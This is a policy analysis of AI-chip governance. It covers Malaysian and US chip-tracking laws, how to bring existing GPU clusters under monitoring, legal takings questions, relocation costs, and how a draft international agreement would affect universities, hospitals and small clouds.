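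The plan was still at an early stage in late November. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the Digital Ministry expected to put a bill before Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. The minister said the disclosure duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls. His ministry didn't yet have details of the datacenters' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, blamed confidentiality agreements and the lack of any rule requiring operators to disclose such details. He added that companies renting out space often can't see who ultimately uses the computing. He wants a secure reporting system set up first.

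Datacenters would also have to report their electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that this can't give a reliable chip count, because an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its rated power. If the AI chips in a building draw 700 kW in total, they could be 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s at full power, or 2,000 H100s at half power. Cooling and other equipment add uncertainty. Power figures can still expose a large lie. A datacenter that has declared 5,000 H100s but uses almost no electricity probably doesn't have them, or hasn't installed them yet.

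The minister didn't say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Both omissions matter, because an importer could declare 1,000 chips, export them and show an inspector 1,000 others. More usefully, officials would follow a datacenter throughout its life, not only when approving it, and they have offered to tell US authorities which facilities hold particular GPUs.

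### The US Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a similar record of exported chips. It would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location before they can be exported. It would also let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every such chip abroad, and require exporters to supply the information. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

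Later drafts made the location check more flexible. A July 2025 version, in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted regular on-site audits or inventories, certifications by US-based companies that control the chips, or electronic checks. It kept the power to maintain a record but did not direct the department to require anything like a kill switch. A House committee approved a substitute text 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

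The electronic check works like the one Aguirre proposes, with a trusted server timing the chip's signed reply. The timing can show that a chip registered in Malaysia is not in Malaysia, but not which building it is in. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract the chip's secret key and fake the replies. A domestic register would therefore still need addresses and visits, though inspectors could use the timing results to decide where to go first.

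In March 2026, the chip makers' association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The company's later conduct gives his account some support. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

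The bill was not law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. This version would require exported chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final text had not been published, so it was unclear whether the power to keep a central record had survived. Without that power, the government might be warned when a chip went astray but would have no complete list of the others.

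If the power survives, the American and Malaysian records could be checked against each other. If both included serial numbers, comparing them would immediately reveal any chip that the US had listed in a Malaysian datacenter but the datacenter hadn't declared.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could only learn where a chip had gone, but Foster's plan might prevent an unlicensed chip from connecting at all. If that applied within the United States, owners would have a strong reason to register. Older chips without the mechanism would keep working, and officials would still have to find them.

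## Bringing existing clusters under the rule

Suppose the company with 200 H100s in its basement bought them two years before the law passed. It broke no rule, and it may have borrowed money against the chips. A state should only have to deal with this problem once because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the stock of untracked chips can't grow if the state tracks every new chip from the factory. But how the state treats the old chips will determine how much computing stays hidden from inspectors in the years after the law passes.

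### Five ways to treat old chips

Treating these chips more leniently than new ones is called grandfathering. A legislature has roughly five options, some of them not lenient at all.

| Treatment | Cost to the owner | Cost to the state | What it leaves unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | None | None at first | Everything, indefinitely |
| Registration in place | Paperwork and occasional visits | Inspectors for many small sites | What the chips compute |
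| Use until end of life, without expansion or resale | The chips' resale value | Checking that nobody sells or replaces them | What the chips compute, for years |
| Relocation, with remote access | Rent, moving and downtime | Making sure there is enough space | Very little, once the chips arrive |
| Purchase or destruction | The chips, perhaps with compensation | The purchase price | Nothing |

None of the five helps with chips that an owner conceals.

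Owners could start registering their chips immediately, without moving them. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in a building and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They also expect that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. An owner could therefore register now and accept monitoring later. This might suit a company with 30 H100s, which would need 13 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would be less suitable for a company with 200, which would need only two months.

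Letting owners use existing chips until end of life resembles how American towns usually treat a shop that predates residential zoning. The shop can stay open but can't expand. Early planners expected such buildings to disappear, but many are still there. A chip law would have a similar problem if it let owners replace failed chips, because a cluster could then run indefinitely. The law should forbid replacements and set an end-of-life date, such as five years after manufacture, because owners could otherwise decide for themselves when a chip's life ends.

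In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues use size to decide which sites must relocate their chips. Datacenters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay in place if the operator can secure them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 must move to a manageable number of secure facilities. They give no general rule for sites in between, but any chips that nobody can adequately secure or monitor must move.

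Under the same appendix, governments can run the chips they buy in declared facilities instead of destroying them. They can also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret.

### Why exempt clusters stay dangerous

The argument for permanent exemption is that old chips soon become a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, equated 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world's stock in April 2026, which puts the total at around 20 million. An exempt cluster of 10,000 would be 0.05% of that, or 0.005% if the world's stock grew tenfold.

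But the cluster would be no slower. According to the table in MIRI's appendix, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 1.2 days, no matter how many chips anyone else owns. Over six years, the exempt owner could complete more than 1,800 banned runs. If algorithms also kept improving, each run would produce a more capable model than the last.

A general exemption would also cover the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. If one job could use all of Google's chips at half speed, it would repeat the largest training run of 2025 in 28 hours. A legislature could limit the exemption to small clusters, but it would then be setting a higher size threshold for old chips, which it would have to justify like any other threshold.

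Exempt chips would matter less if they wore out quickly. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These are accounting estimates of how long servers stay useful, and critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that the true figure is two or three years. But cloud companies have kept some chips in service for longer than any of these periods. Microsoft, for example, rented out machines with NVIDIA's V100, a chip from 2017, until September 2025.

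Cloud companies retire chips mostly because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, but someone training an illegal model might not care about the bill. If a tenth of the working chips in a 10,000-chip cluster failed each year and the owner replaced none, over 5,300 would still work after six years. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. At that failure rate, the cluster would take 61 years to shrink to 16 chips.

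### MIRI's timetable

Scher and colleagues would bring in the largest clusters first, on a faster schedule than the example in their notes to Article V. The first two columns of the table show the dates. The other two compare those dates with how long a banned run would take if the owner started it on the day the agreement took effect.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Monitored by | Time for the smallest to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned runs the largest could finish first |
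|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 8, with 100,000 chips |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 8 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 6 |

The deadlines work well for the smallest cluster in each group, which would come under monitoring at about the time it could finish its first training run, but they give the largest clusters too much time. A company with 900 H100s could go unmonitored for 100 days, though it would need only 13 days for each run. The state could close most of this gap by basing each owner's deadline on how many chips it has, or by requiring owners of larger clusters to stop training until an inspector has visited.

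Scher and colleagues expect most chips to come under monitoring early, even though most clusters won't, because a few sites hold most of the chips. Their estimate assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to a 2025 dataset by Konstantin Pilz and others. Pilz and his coauthors thought the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it may well undercount small clusters because large ones are easier to find.

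Epoch's ownership figures support the same conclusion with less guesswork, but they mostly don't show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. A government could therefore begin with owners, by ordering anyone with more than 10,000 chips in total to declare every site on the first day. Declarations from five owners would cover most of the world's computing power.

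The timetable also seems to contradict the agreement it belongs to. Article V gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows until year 2 for clusters of 16 to 100.

On a strict reading, the 120-day deadline is binding and the appendix only forecasts how long the search will take. Every state with an undiscovered cluster would be in breach on day 121, however hard it had tried to find it. These states could accuse each other of cheating and technically be right.

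The other reading is that the two years are for officials to find the owners who didn't report. According to the appendix, owners have to report their clusters from the first day, and the authorities should have all the reports by day 100. This reading makes more sense, but it doesn't fit the wording of Article V, which requires states to have found and moved everything in 120 days. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that states may first have to build more datacenter space, so even reported chips might miss that deadline. A final text could give owners 30 days to report, set a later date for moving reported chips, and require states to keep making reasonable efforts to find the rest.

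### Splitting and hiding chips before the deadline

The draft bans splitting up clusters, concealing chips, or reassigning them to escape the rule. It also bans doing any of these "to cause" a covered cluster to stop being one, which could prohibit an innocent sale. If a company with three H100 servers sells one because it needs the money, the remaining two are no longer a covered cluster. A national law should allow the sale if the company reports it and names the buyer.

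The ban's bigger problem is that it applies only once the agreement is in force. Until then, the company in the basement could lawfully send its 25 servers to 13 offices. It could also hide them, since an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and one lorry could carry all 25 away in a night.

Smugglers have already moved far larger numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. New chips are probably easier to divert during a sale than installed chips are to remove, since a datacenter's staff would notice empty racks, although at a small company the staff may be the ones removing the chips.

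Legislators could count clusters as they stood on the day the bill was published. Congress often backdates tax changes in a similar way, so that nobody can rearrange their affairs while it debates. Sales records and electricity bills would help show what an owner had on that day. Scher and colleagues would also have authorities keep track of clusters above 1,000 before the agreement starts, and send officials to the major datacenters on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Neither of these measures would cover a small cluster in someone's basement.

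*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a state that lets chips "go missing" and diverts them to a secret datacenter. The state's claim to have lost them is believable only if chips really do go missing fairly often. Losing old chips through carelessness would therefore make deliberate cheating easier to deny, even if those losses were all honest mistakes.

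### The machine-gun register

The US registers privately owned machine guns, but its first attempt to register those people already had was flawed. *National Firearms Act*, a history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, explains that a 1934 law taxed sales of machine guns and required people who had unregistered ones to register them. Federal officials could pass the registrations to state authorities, who could use them to prosecute the owners. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right against self-incrimination, which made the law almost unenforceable.

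Congress responded by barring prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of earlier offences. It also opened a 30-day amnesty that ended on 1 December 1968. Owners registered tens of thousands of weapons, but nobody knows how many they did not register. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General says any weapon left unregistered became contraband, which the owner could only forfeit or surrender.

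A chip law would need similar immunity, especially for individuals, who can claim the right against self-incrimination, unlike American companies. But it shouldn't copy the permanent cut-off for registration. Someone who finds an unregistered machine gun in a dead relative's attic can't make it legal, so they may think it safest to say nothing. A chip authority could instead accept late declarations, with a fine that rises each month, so that it still learns about hidden clusters.

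In 1986 Congress banned civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns but let them keep and trade those already registered. OutdoorHub's *Court Rules That ‘Machine Guns’ are Not Protected by Second Amendment* reports a court's count of 175,977 such guns in civilian hands. Prices have since risen steeply. An M16 rifle that cost about $1,200 in 1986 now costs $25,000 to $40,000, according to Boise Gun Club, a hobbyists' site and so a rough guide at best.

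Exempt chips wouldn't appreciate like this, because better chips come out every year, whereas a rifle from 1986 still works as well as ever. But an exempt chip would be worth more than an identical monitored one to anyone who wanted to avoid inspectors, so the exemption should belong to the owner and end when the chip is sold.

The register itself has had errors. Owners worried that these could lead to wrongful convictions, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007). The review found that staff entered data inconsistently and didn't promptly correct discrepancies. FindLaw describes a case in which ATF approved a man's application to make a machine gun, then admitted its mistake and told him that keeping the gun would be illegal. He sued, partly over the loss of his property, and Judge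 Southwick (2016) upheld the dismissal of his case. A chip owner who relied on a mistaken exemption might also lose in court unless the statute protected them.

In 1984 ATF's director told Congress that registered machine guns were so rarely used in crime that they weren't a law enforcement problem. So grandfathering can work when the owners are known and each exempt item can do only limited harm. A registered cluster of 20 H100s might meet both conditions, but a cluster of 10,000 can do too much harm to meet the second.

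### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a small number of very large objects, as a state would when bringing its biggest datacenters under the rule. The US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and the treaty named the ships to be scrapped. Each navy had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. A chip law could also set two deadlines, an early one for shutting down a cluster and a later one for moving it to a licensed datacenter. An owner can switch off a cluster in an afternoon, and inspectors can seal it, long before a licensed datacenter has room for it.

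Naming each ship made the scrapping easy to check, and the navies largely carried it out. Naming them also led to bargaining over individual ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for, and the US and Britain got extra ships in return. A government negotiating over named datacenters should expect similar bargaining.

The treaty's exceptions mattered more in the end. It let navies turn some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, including Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Navies also built many cruisers right at the 10,000-ton limit, above which a ship counted as a battleship. Chip owners would have the same reason to buy clusters of exactly 16 chips. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and when the limits expired two years later, the converted ships were still in service.

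### What moving or buying the chips would cost

The 200 H100s in the basement need about 255 kilowatts. The property firm CBRE put the average asking rent for a space of that size at $184 per kilowatt per month in the main US datacenter markets at the end of 2024. The company that owns the chips would therefore pay about $560,000 a year, not counting electricity, but it would save whatever it now spends on cooling and guarding the basement. The rent is 9% of the $6.25 million that the chips would have cost at MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

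A government could spare owners this expense by paying the rent or buying the chips. The total cost depends on how many chips are in clusters that have to move, which nobody has measured. The table uses three guesses, assuming a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Share of the world's stock that must move | H100-equivalents | Cost to buy, at 2025 prices | Rent for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
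| 2% | 400,000 | $12.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | 1 million | $31 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | 2 million | $63 billion | $5.6 billion |

The true share is unlikely to be much above the last row. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3.36 million chips, about 17% of the total, belong to owners outside China that Epoch couldn't individually identify or that were too small to list separately. Some of those owners' clusters will be large enough to stay in place. For comparison, buying the entire world stock would cost about $625 billion.

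The purchase figures are probably too high, because they use the price of new chips. A government would normally owe the market value of used ones, and it could recover some of the money by reselling them to licensed datacenters. The rents are probably too low, because datacenter space is scarce. CBRE's vacancy rate implies that the main US markets had only about 130 megawatts free at the end of 2024, and the 400,000 chips in the first row need 510. Even if only half of those chips were in the US, they would need about twice the free capacity.

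Scher and colleagues also suggest cheaper inducements, such as subsidised electricity for owners who move early. If the government bought chips at a price that fell every month, owners would also have a reason to sell early. A generous fixed price would encourage people to buy old chips just to resell them to the government.

### When the US government would have to pay

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could deliberately take the chips and pay for them. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove the obligation to pay, because the Constitution overrides treaties. Whether the government owes anything for a milder measure depends largely on how Congress writes the law.

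**Relocation.** In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop in some years (47% in one) to support prices was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim to any profit from the raisins. A law ordering the company to deliver its chips to a government warehouse would look similar. A law that let it choose any licensed datacenter, keep its title and go on using the chips would look more like zoning. In zoning cases, courts weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Extra costs of 9% a year probably wouldn't make the law a taking, since owners have lost such cases after much larger losses.

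**Inspection.** *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court called this a taking too. But it said governments can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence, citing inspections of nuclear materials as an example. This favours a licensing scheme over a right of entry that isn't tied to a licence.

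The exception may not cover everything, because the licence has to be a genuine benefit. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers accepted the programme in return for permission to sell raisins, just as pesticide makers disclose their data for permission to sell pesticides. Chief Justice Roberts replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court would have to decide whether AI chips are dangerous enough, as pesticides are, for a licence to count as a benefit. The government would have a stronger argument about 100,000 chips in a datacenter than about three servers in an office.

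Permanently installed cameras could also be a taking. In 1982 the Court held that a small cable-television box on a landlady's roof was a taking because it was permanent. New York later set the compensation at one dollar, so the government might not owe much even if it lost a case about cameras.

**Destruction without payment.** In December 2018 ATF gave owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, 90 days to destroy or surrender them without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims for compensation in 2021. It reasoned that they had never had a right to keep the devices because, on ATF's reading, an existing law already banned them. The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in 2024 by ruling that bump stocks aren't machine guns. The reasoning wouldn't apply to chips anyway, since no existing US law bans owning them.

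Another appeals court gave the government a more useful argument in 2020, when it upheld Maryland's ban on bump stocks. It reasoned that the state hadn't taken the devices because it had neither kept them nor given them to anyone else. Other courts may disagree, and an owner with $6 million worth of chips would have good reason to sue, so a government that planned to destroy chips should budget to compensate their owners.

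A ban on resale is legally safer. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, including ones that people had acquired lawfully, because the owners could still keep and display them. Under a resale ban, the company could likewise keep and use its chips.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It lets the state government restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that discriminate by race, and few laws meet it.

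If Montana itself adopted a datacenter-only rule, it would have to show that moving 17 H100s out of an office was necessary and that no milder measure would work. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly a compelling interest, but an owner could argue that registering the chips where they were would have been enough, and for a cluster that small the owner might win. The state would have an easier case against the owner of 10,000 chips.

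Montana's law wouldn't stop Congress from imposing a federal rule, because federal law overrides state law, but it could make the rule harder to enforce. In a 1997 case about background checks on gun buyers, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't order state officials to run a federal programme. Montana could therefore refuse to help look for chips, and federal inspectors would have to visit every small site themselves.

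Montana's law is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature could repeal it or write an exception into a later law. A constitutional amendment, which some New Hampshire legislators have proposed, would be much harder to undo.

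## Handling universities, companies and small clouds

Few academics use enough AI chips to come near a 16-chip limit by themselves. But universities usually keep their researchers' chips together, and the limit applies to everything in the building. So a researcher who never uses more than four chips might still have to move all of them.

### What these holders own

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for an experiment. The typical answer was one to eight GPUs, usually for days at a time. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the language researchers surveyed had access to fewer than eight GPUs. But 15 of the 229 people who gave a number had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for about 86% of the GPUs counted.

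Published papers show much the same. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from three leading language-processing conferences. The median hardware speed in 2025 was 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, equal to four A100s or about 1.3 H100s. Only 11.7% of the papers that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more. These figures are probably somewhat low. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 papers with what their authors said when asked, and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported.

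These researchers share far larger clusters. Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, collected figures from nine institutions in October 2024. The table shows five of those institutions, along with three national supercomputers whose operators publish their size.

| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Covered by MIRI's draft? |
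|---|---|---|---|
| University of Western Australia | 38, mixed | 12 at most | Depends on their memory |
| University of Sydney | 108 V100s | about 14 | Yes, on memory alone |
| University of Adelaide | 200 A100s (40 GB) | 63 | Yes |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | 444 H100s | 444 | Yes |
| Monash University | 490, mixed | fewer than 490 | Yes |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | about 5,400 | Yes |
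| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | about 10,800 | Yes |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 GH200s | about 24,000 | Yes |

If each Australian institution keeps its chips in one place, the draft covers at least eight of the nine. None of them has 1,000 H100-equivalents, so all eight would have to move their chips under the draft's appendix.

Small clouds and private companies publish much less. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI clouds, said in its March 2025 prospectus that it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 datacenters, or about 8,000 per site. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that own a few hundred chips or only a few servers. Their chips are among the 3.36 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list under other owners. Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have ready access to records of academic purchases, so universities will probably be among the easiest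 small owners to find.

### Five cases

The table applies MIRI's draft to five holders, all invented except the supercomputer. The deadlines combine Article V with MIRI's appendix, and the rents are based on CBRE's average for the end of 2024.

| Holder | Size | Covered? | What it must do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University department | Three eight-chip A100 servers (80 GB chips) | Yes, on memory alone | Report at once, move by day 120 | $14,000 a year in rent for each server moved |
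| National supercomputer (Isambard-AI) | 5,448 chips | Yes | Report at once, accept monitoring by day 10 | Perhaps £300,000 a year for inspectors, plus equipment |
| Hospital | Four eight-chip H100 servers | Yes | Report at once, move by day 120 | $45,000 a year in rent if two servers can stay |
| Small cloud in a shared datacenter | 600 H100s | Yes | Report at once, accept monitoring by day 100, move by day 120 if the site doesn't qualify | Little if the site qualifies, otherwise $200,000 in lost income for each idle week |
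| Marketplace | 250 eight-chip H100 servers at 180 addresses | Only if servers work together | Stop joint jobs on day 1 | Software, identity checks and lost customers |

The department's 24 A100s have less than half the speed of 16 H100s. A100s can't train at 8-bit floating-point precision, so at half their top speed they would need about eight and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A neighbour with 16 H100s could do it in two years and is exempt. The memory limit is aimed at distributed training and covers this department unintentionally. If its A100s were the 40 GB version, the draft wouldn't cover them.

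The cheapest solution is to move one server to a declared facility and keep the other two, which together are exactly at the memory limit. Strictly, the ban on splitting clusters forbids this, but a national law should allow it because the server that moves would be monitored. The department would also have to stop running jobs across all three.

The Isambard-AI supercomputer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, so it needs continuous monitoring. Two resident inspectors at an assumed £150,000 each would be a small expense for a machine that cost over £200 million. Getting training runs approved would be more of a nuisance. The whole machine can perform 10²² FLOP in half an hour, and a project using a twentieth of it would need ten hours, so ordinary academic projects would regularly need permission. Unlike most company clusters, supercomputers have scheduling software that already logs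 who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long, which gives inspectors an upper limit on each job's size.

Privacy law is often less of an obstacle to storing data off site than hospitals suppose. US health privacy rules let a hospital store records with an outside company that signs a contract accepting responsibility for them, and the EU's data protection law mainly restricts sending data out of Europe. The requirement to keep data on site more often comes from the hospital's own policy, an ethics committee or an agreement with whoever supplied the data. The hospital can renegotiate these, though perhaps not in 120 days.

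The hospital could keep two servers for patient data and move the other two. A 10 Gbit/s line between the sites would stay under the draft's bandwidth limit and still carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the hospital needs all four servers on site, the authority could declare the server room instead. Thirty-two H100s would take a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so monthly inspections would have a good chance of catching a banned run.

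The draft's exceptions for medical technology don't help here, because they relax the limits on training but not the rule about location. Inspectors also need to check the chips without reading patient records. They can measure power and network traffic safely, but rerunning a job requires using its data. The draft requires safeguards for personal health information when officials review the data for an approved training run. A national law should extend those safeguards to every inspection.

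**The small cloud.** If the landlord gets the shared datacenter approved as a declared facility, the 600 chips can stay in their racks. If the landlord refuses, the cloud has to move 75 servers and may owe rent on the old space until its lease ends. At $2 per chip per hour, it would also lose about $200,000 in income for each week the chips were off. The law could reduce this risk by letting a tenant ask the authority to inspect a building whose owner hasn't applied.

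**The marketplace.** Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people rent out their own computers. In this example no address has more than two servers, so no single owner has a covered cluster. But if the marketplace lets a customer combine servers from different owners, those servers count as one cluster under the draft, spread across dozens of undeclared locations.

Combining servers like this already works. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 eight-chip H100 servers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual approximation, which is enough to need approval under the draft but not to be illegal.

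The marketplace could cap each customer at 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities and block connections between rented machines. A customer could still rent up to the cap from each of several marketplaces, so the authority would need the marketplaces' customer records to detect this. The marketplace should also record where each server is, since it may be the only company that knows.

### What moving involves

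Owners would first have to find space with enough power, since a single eight-chip H100 server can draw more than many older datacenters supply to a whole rack. After the 14 days' notice, they would back up the data, shut the machines down and ship them. Technicians at the new site would then have to rebuild the network between the servers and test it before anyone could log in.

Little would change for most researchers after that, because they already use their university's cluster over a network. Harvard, MIT and several other universities, for example, have kept machines in a shared datacenter in Holyoke, about 90 miles west of Boston, since 2012.

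The data can be harder to move than the chips. The University of Melbourne has one petabyte of temporary storage for its cluster, and the University of New South Wales has 9.5, according to Kitaeff and colleagues. If the storage were full, copying the data over a 10 Gbit/s line would take nine days for Melbourne and three months for New South Wales. Moving the disks by lorry with the chips would often be quicker.

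The nine Australian institutions also have about 112,000 ordinary processor cores, and many of their GPUs share storage with those cores. A university would have to either split the system in two or send everything. Sending everything conflicts with the draft's goal of keeping AI chips away from unrelated computers, but states only have to aim for that goal, and it seems reasonable to relax it for a university with one integrated system.

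Engineers who test cooling systems, measure chip faults or study physical attacks need physical access to the hardware, so they can't do this work over the internet. They usually need no more than 16 H100s, which could stay in the laboratory. A declared facility could set aside a supervised workshop for larger experiments.

A few instruments can't be separated from their computers. The CHIME radio telescope in British Columbia produces roughly 13 terabits of data per second, which about 1,000 graphics chips process in containers beside the antennas. The chips are slow by modern standards, but together they have about 4,000 GB of memory, so the draft would apparently cover them. The authority should declare that site in its current location.

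### The cost of moving 64 chips

Eight H100 servers hold 64 chips, draw up to 81.6 kilowatts and would cost about $2 million to buy at MIRI's 2025 price. The low estimate below uses CBRE's average rent, which is for larger spaces. The high estimate assumes $300 per kilowatt because small tenants generally pay more and rents have been rising. The $2 to $3 an hour for replacement chips is roughly what specialist clouds have charged recently. The other figures are assumptions.

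| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Space, per year | $180,000 | $294,000 |
| A 10 Gbit/s line, per year | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Technicians at the site, per year | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$202,000** | **$350,000** |
| Transport, insurance and reinstallation, once | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Renting other chips for two weeks during the move, once | $43,000 | $65,000 |
| **Total in the first year** | **$265,000** | **$465,000** |

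The table leaves out electricity, which the owner already pays for, and any savings from closing the old server room. The yearly cost is 10% to 17% of the chips' purchase price. This is a serious expense for a university laboratory, but renting 64 H100s for a year at $2 an hour would cost $1.1 million.

Owners therefore have a strong interest in keeping their chips when they move. Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that a university could buy an eight-chip A100 server for under $200,000, while reserving an equivalent machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Amazon cut its prices in 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. But 85% of the academics in their survey had no budget for cloud computing, so a law requiring them to rent instead would in practice take their computing away.

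### Clusters between 1,000 and 10,000

MIRI's appendix has no general rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Alps is just above that range, so it could stay in place if its operator secured it. Isambard-AI has half as many chips of the same kind, which puts it within the range, and the draft doesn't make clear what would happen to it.

Even the smallest of these clusters could finish a banned run within two weeks, so an authority would want to monitor all of them continuously, as it would larger ones. Whether it has enough inspectors and somewhere to move the chips matters more than how fast a cluster could finish a run.

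The rough worldwide counts for 2023 imply 1,700 to 4,700 datacenters with between 1 and 10 megawatts. If one in ten holds a large AI cluster, stationing two resident inspectors at each would take 340 to 940 people. That is a lot, but a coalition of states could hire them. Finding space to move the clusters into would be harder. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6.4 megawatts, which was 5% of the free capacity in the main US markets at the end of 2024. Large research machines are also often liquid-cooled, with plumbing built into the building.

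Inspectors can limit and record the traffic leaving a site without moving its chips. This would make it harder for several such sites to work together, which is the argument for moving the chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 datacenters with 5,000 H100s each that jointly carry out a run meant for 100,000. They think a state would gladly pay 30% more to hide a violation this way.

Operators in this range should therefore stay where they are by default, provided that by a fixed date they can control who enters, accept inspectors and limit outside connections. An operator that fails would have to move. A small cloud in a badly secured warehouse might well fail, while a national laboratory probably wouldn't.

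### Incentives and shared facilities

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments offer tax incentives or infrastructure support to small owners, such as universities and small startups, who move their chips into large datacenters. Tax incentives would do little for these two groups, since American universities mostly pay no income tax and many startups have no profits to tax. Grants or direct contributions to their datacenter rent would work better.

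This needn't cost universities much. The nine Australian institutions have about 2,200 GPUs. Even if each GPU drew as much power as an H100, housing them at the US rent CBRE reports would cost about $6 million a year. Kitaeff and colleagues put the replacement value of the institutions' whole computing infrastructure at 144 million Australian dollars.

The other suggestion is a shared national facility, cheap enough that small institutions don't need to own chips. Scher and Thiergart mention the US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. Hao and colleagues also recommend shared, affordable computing, though their aim is to let more people take part in research. A shared facility could offer some researchers more than they have now, since 41% in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several servers.

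Sharing has drawbacks too. Some respondents to that survey waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Access is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. A small college that gave up its own server might have to wait behind researchers from these universities.

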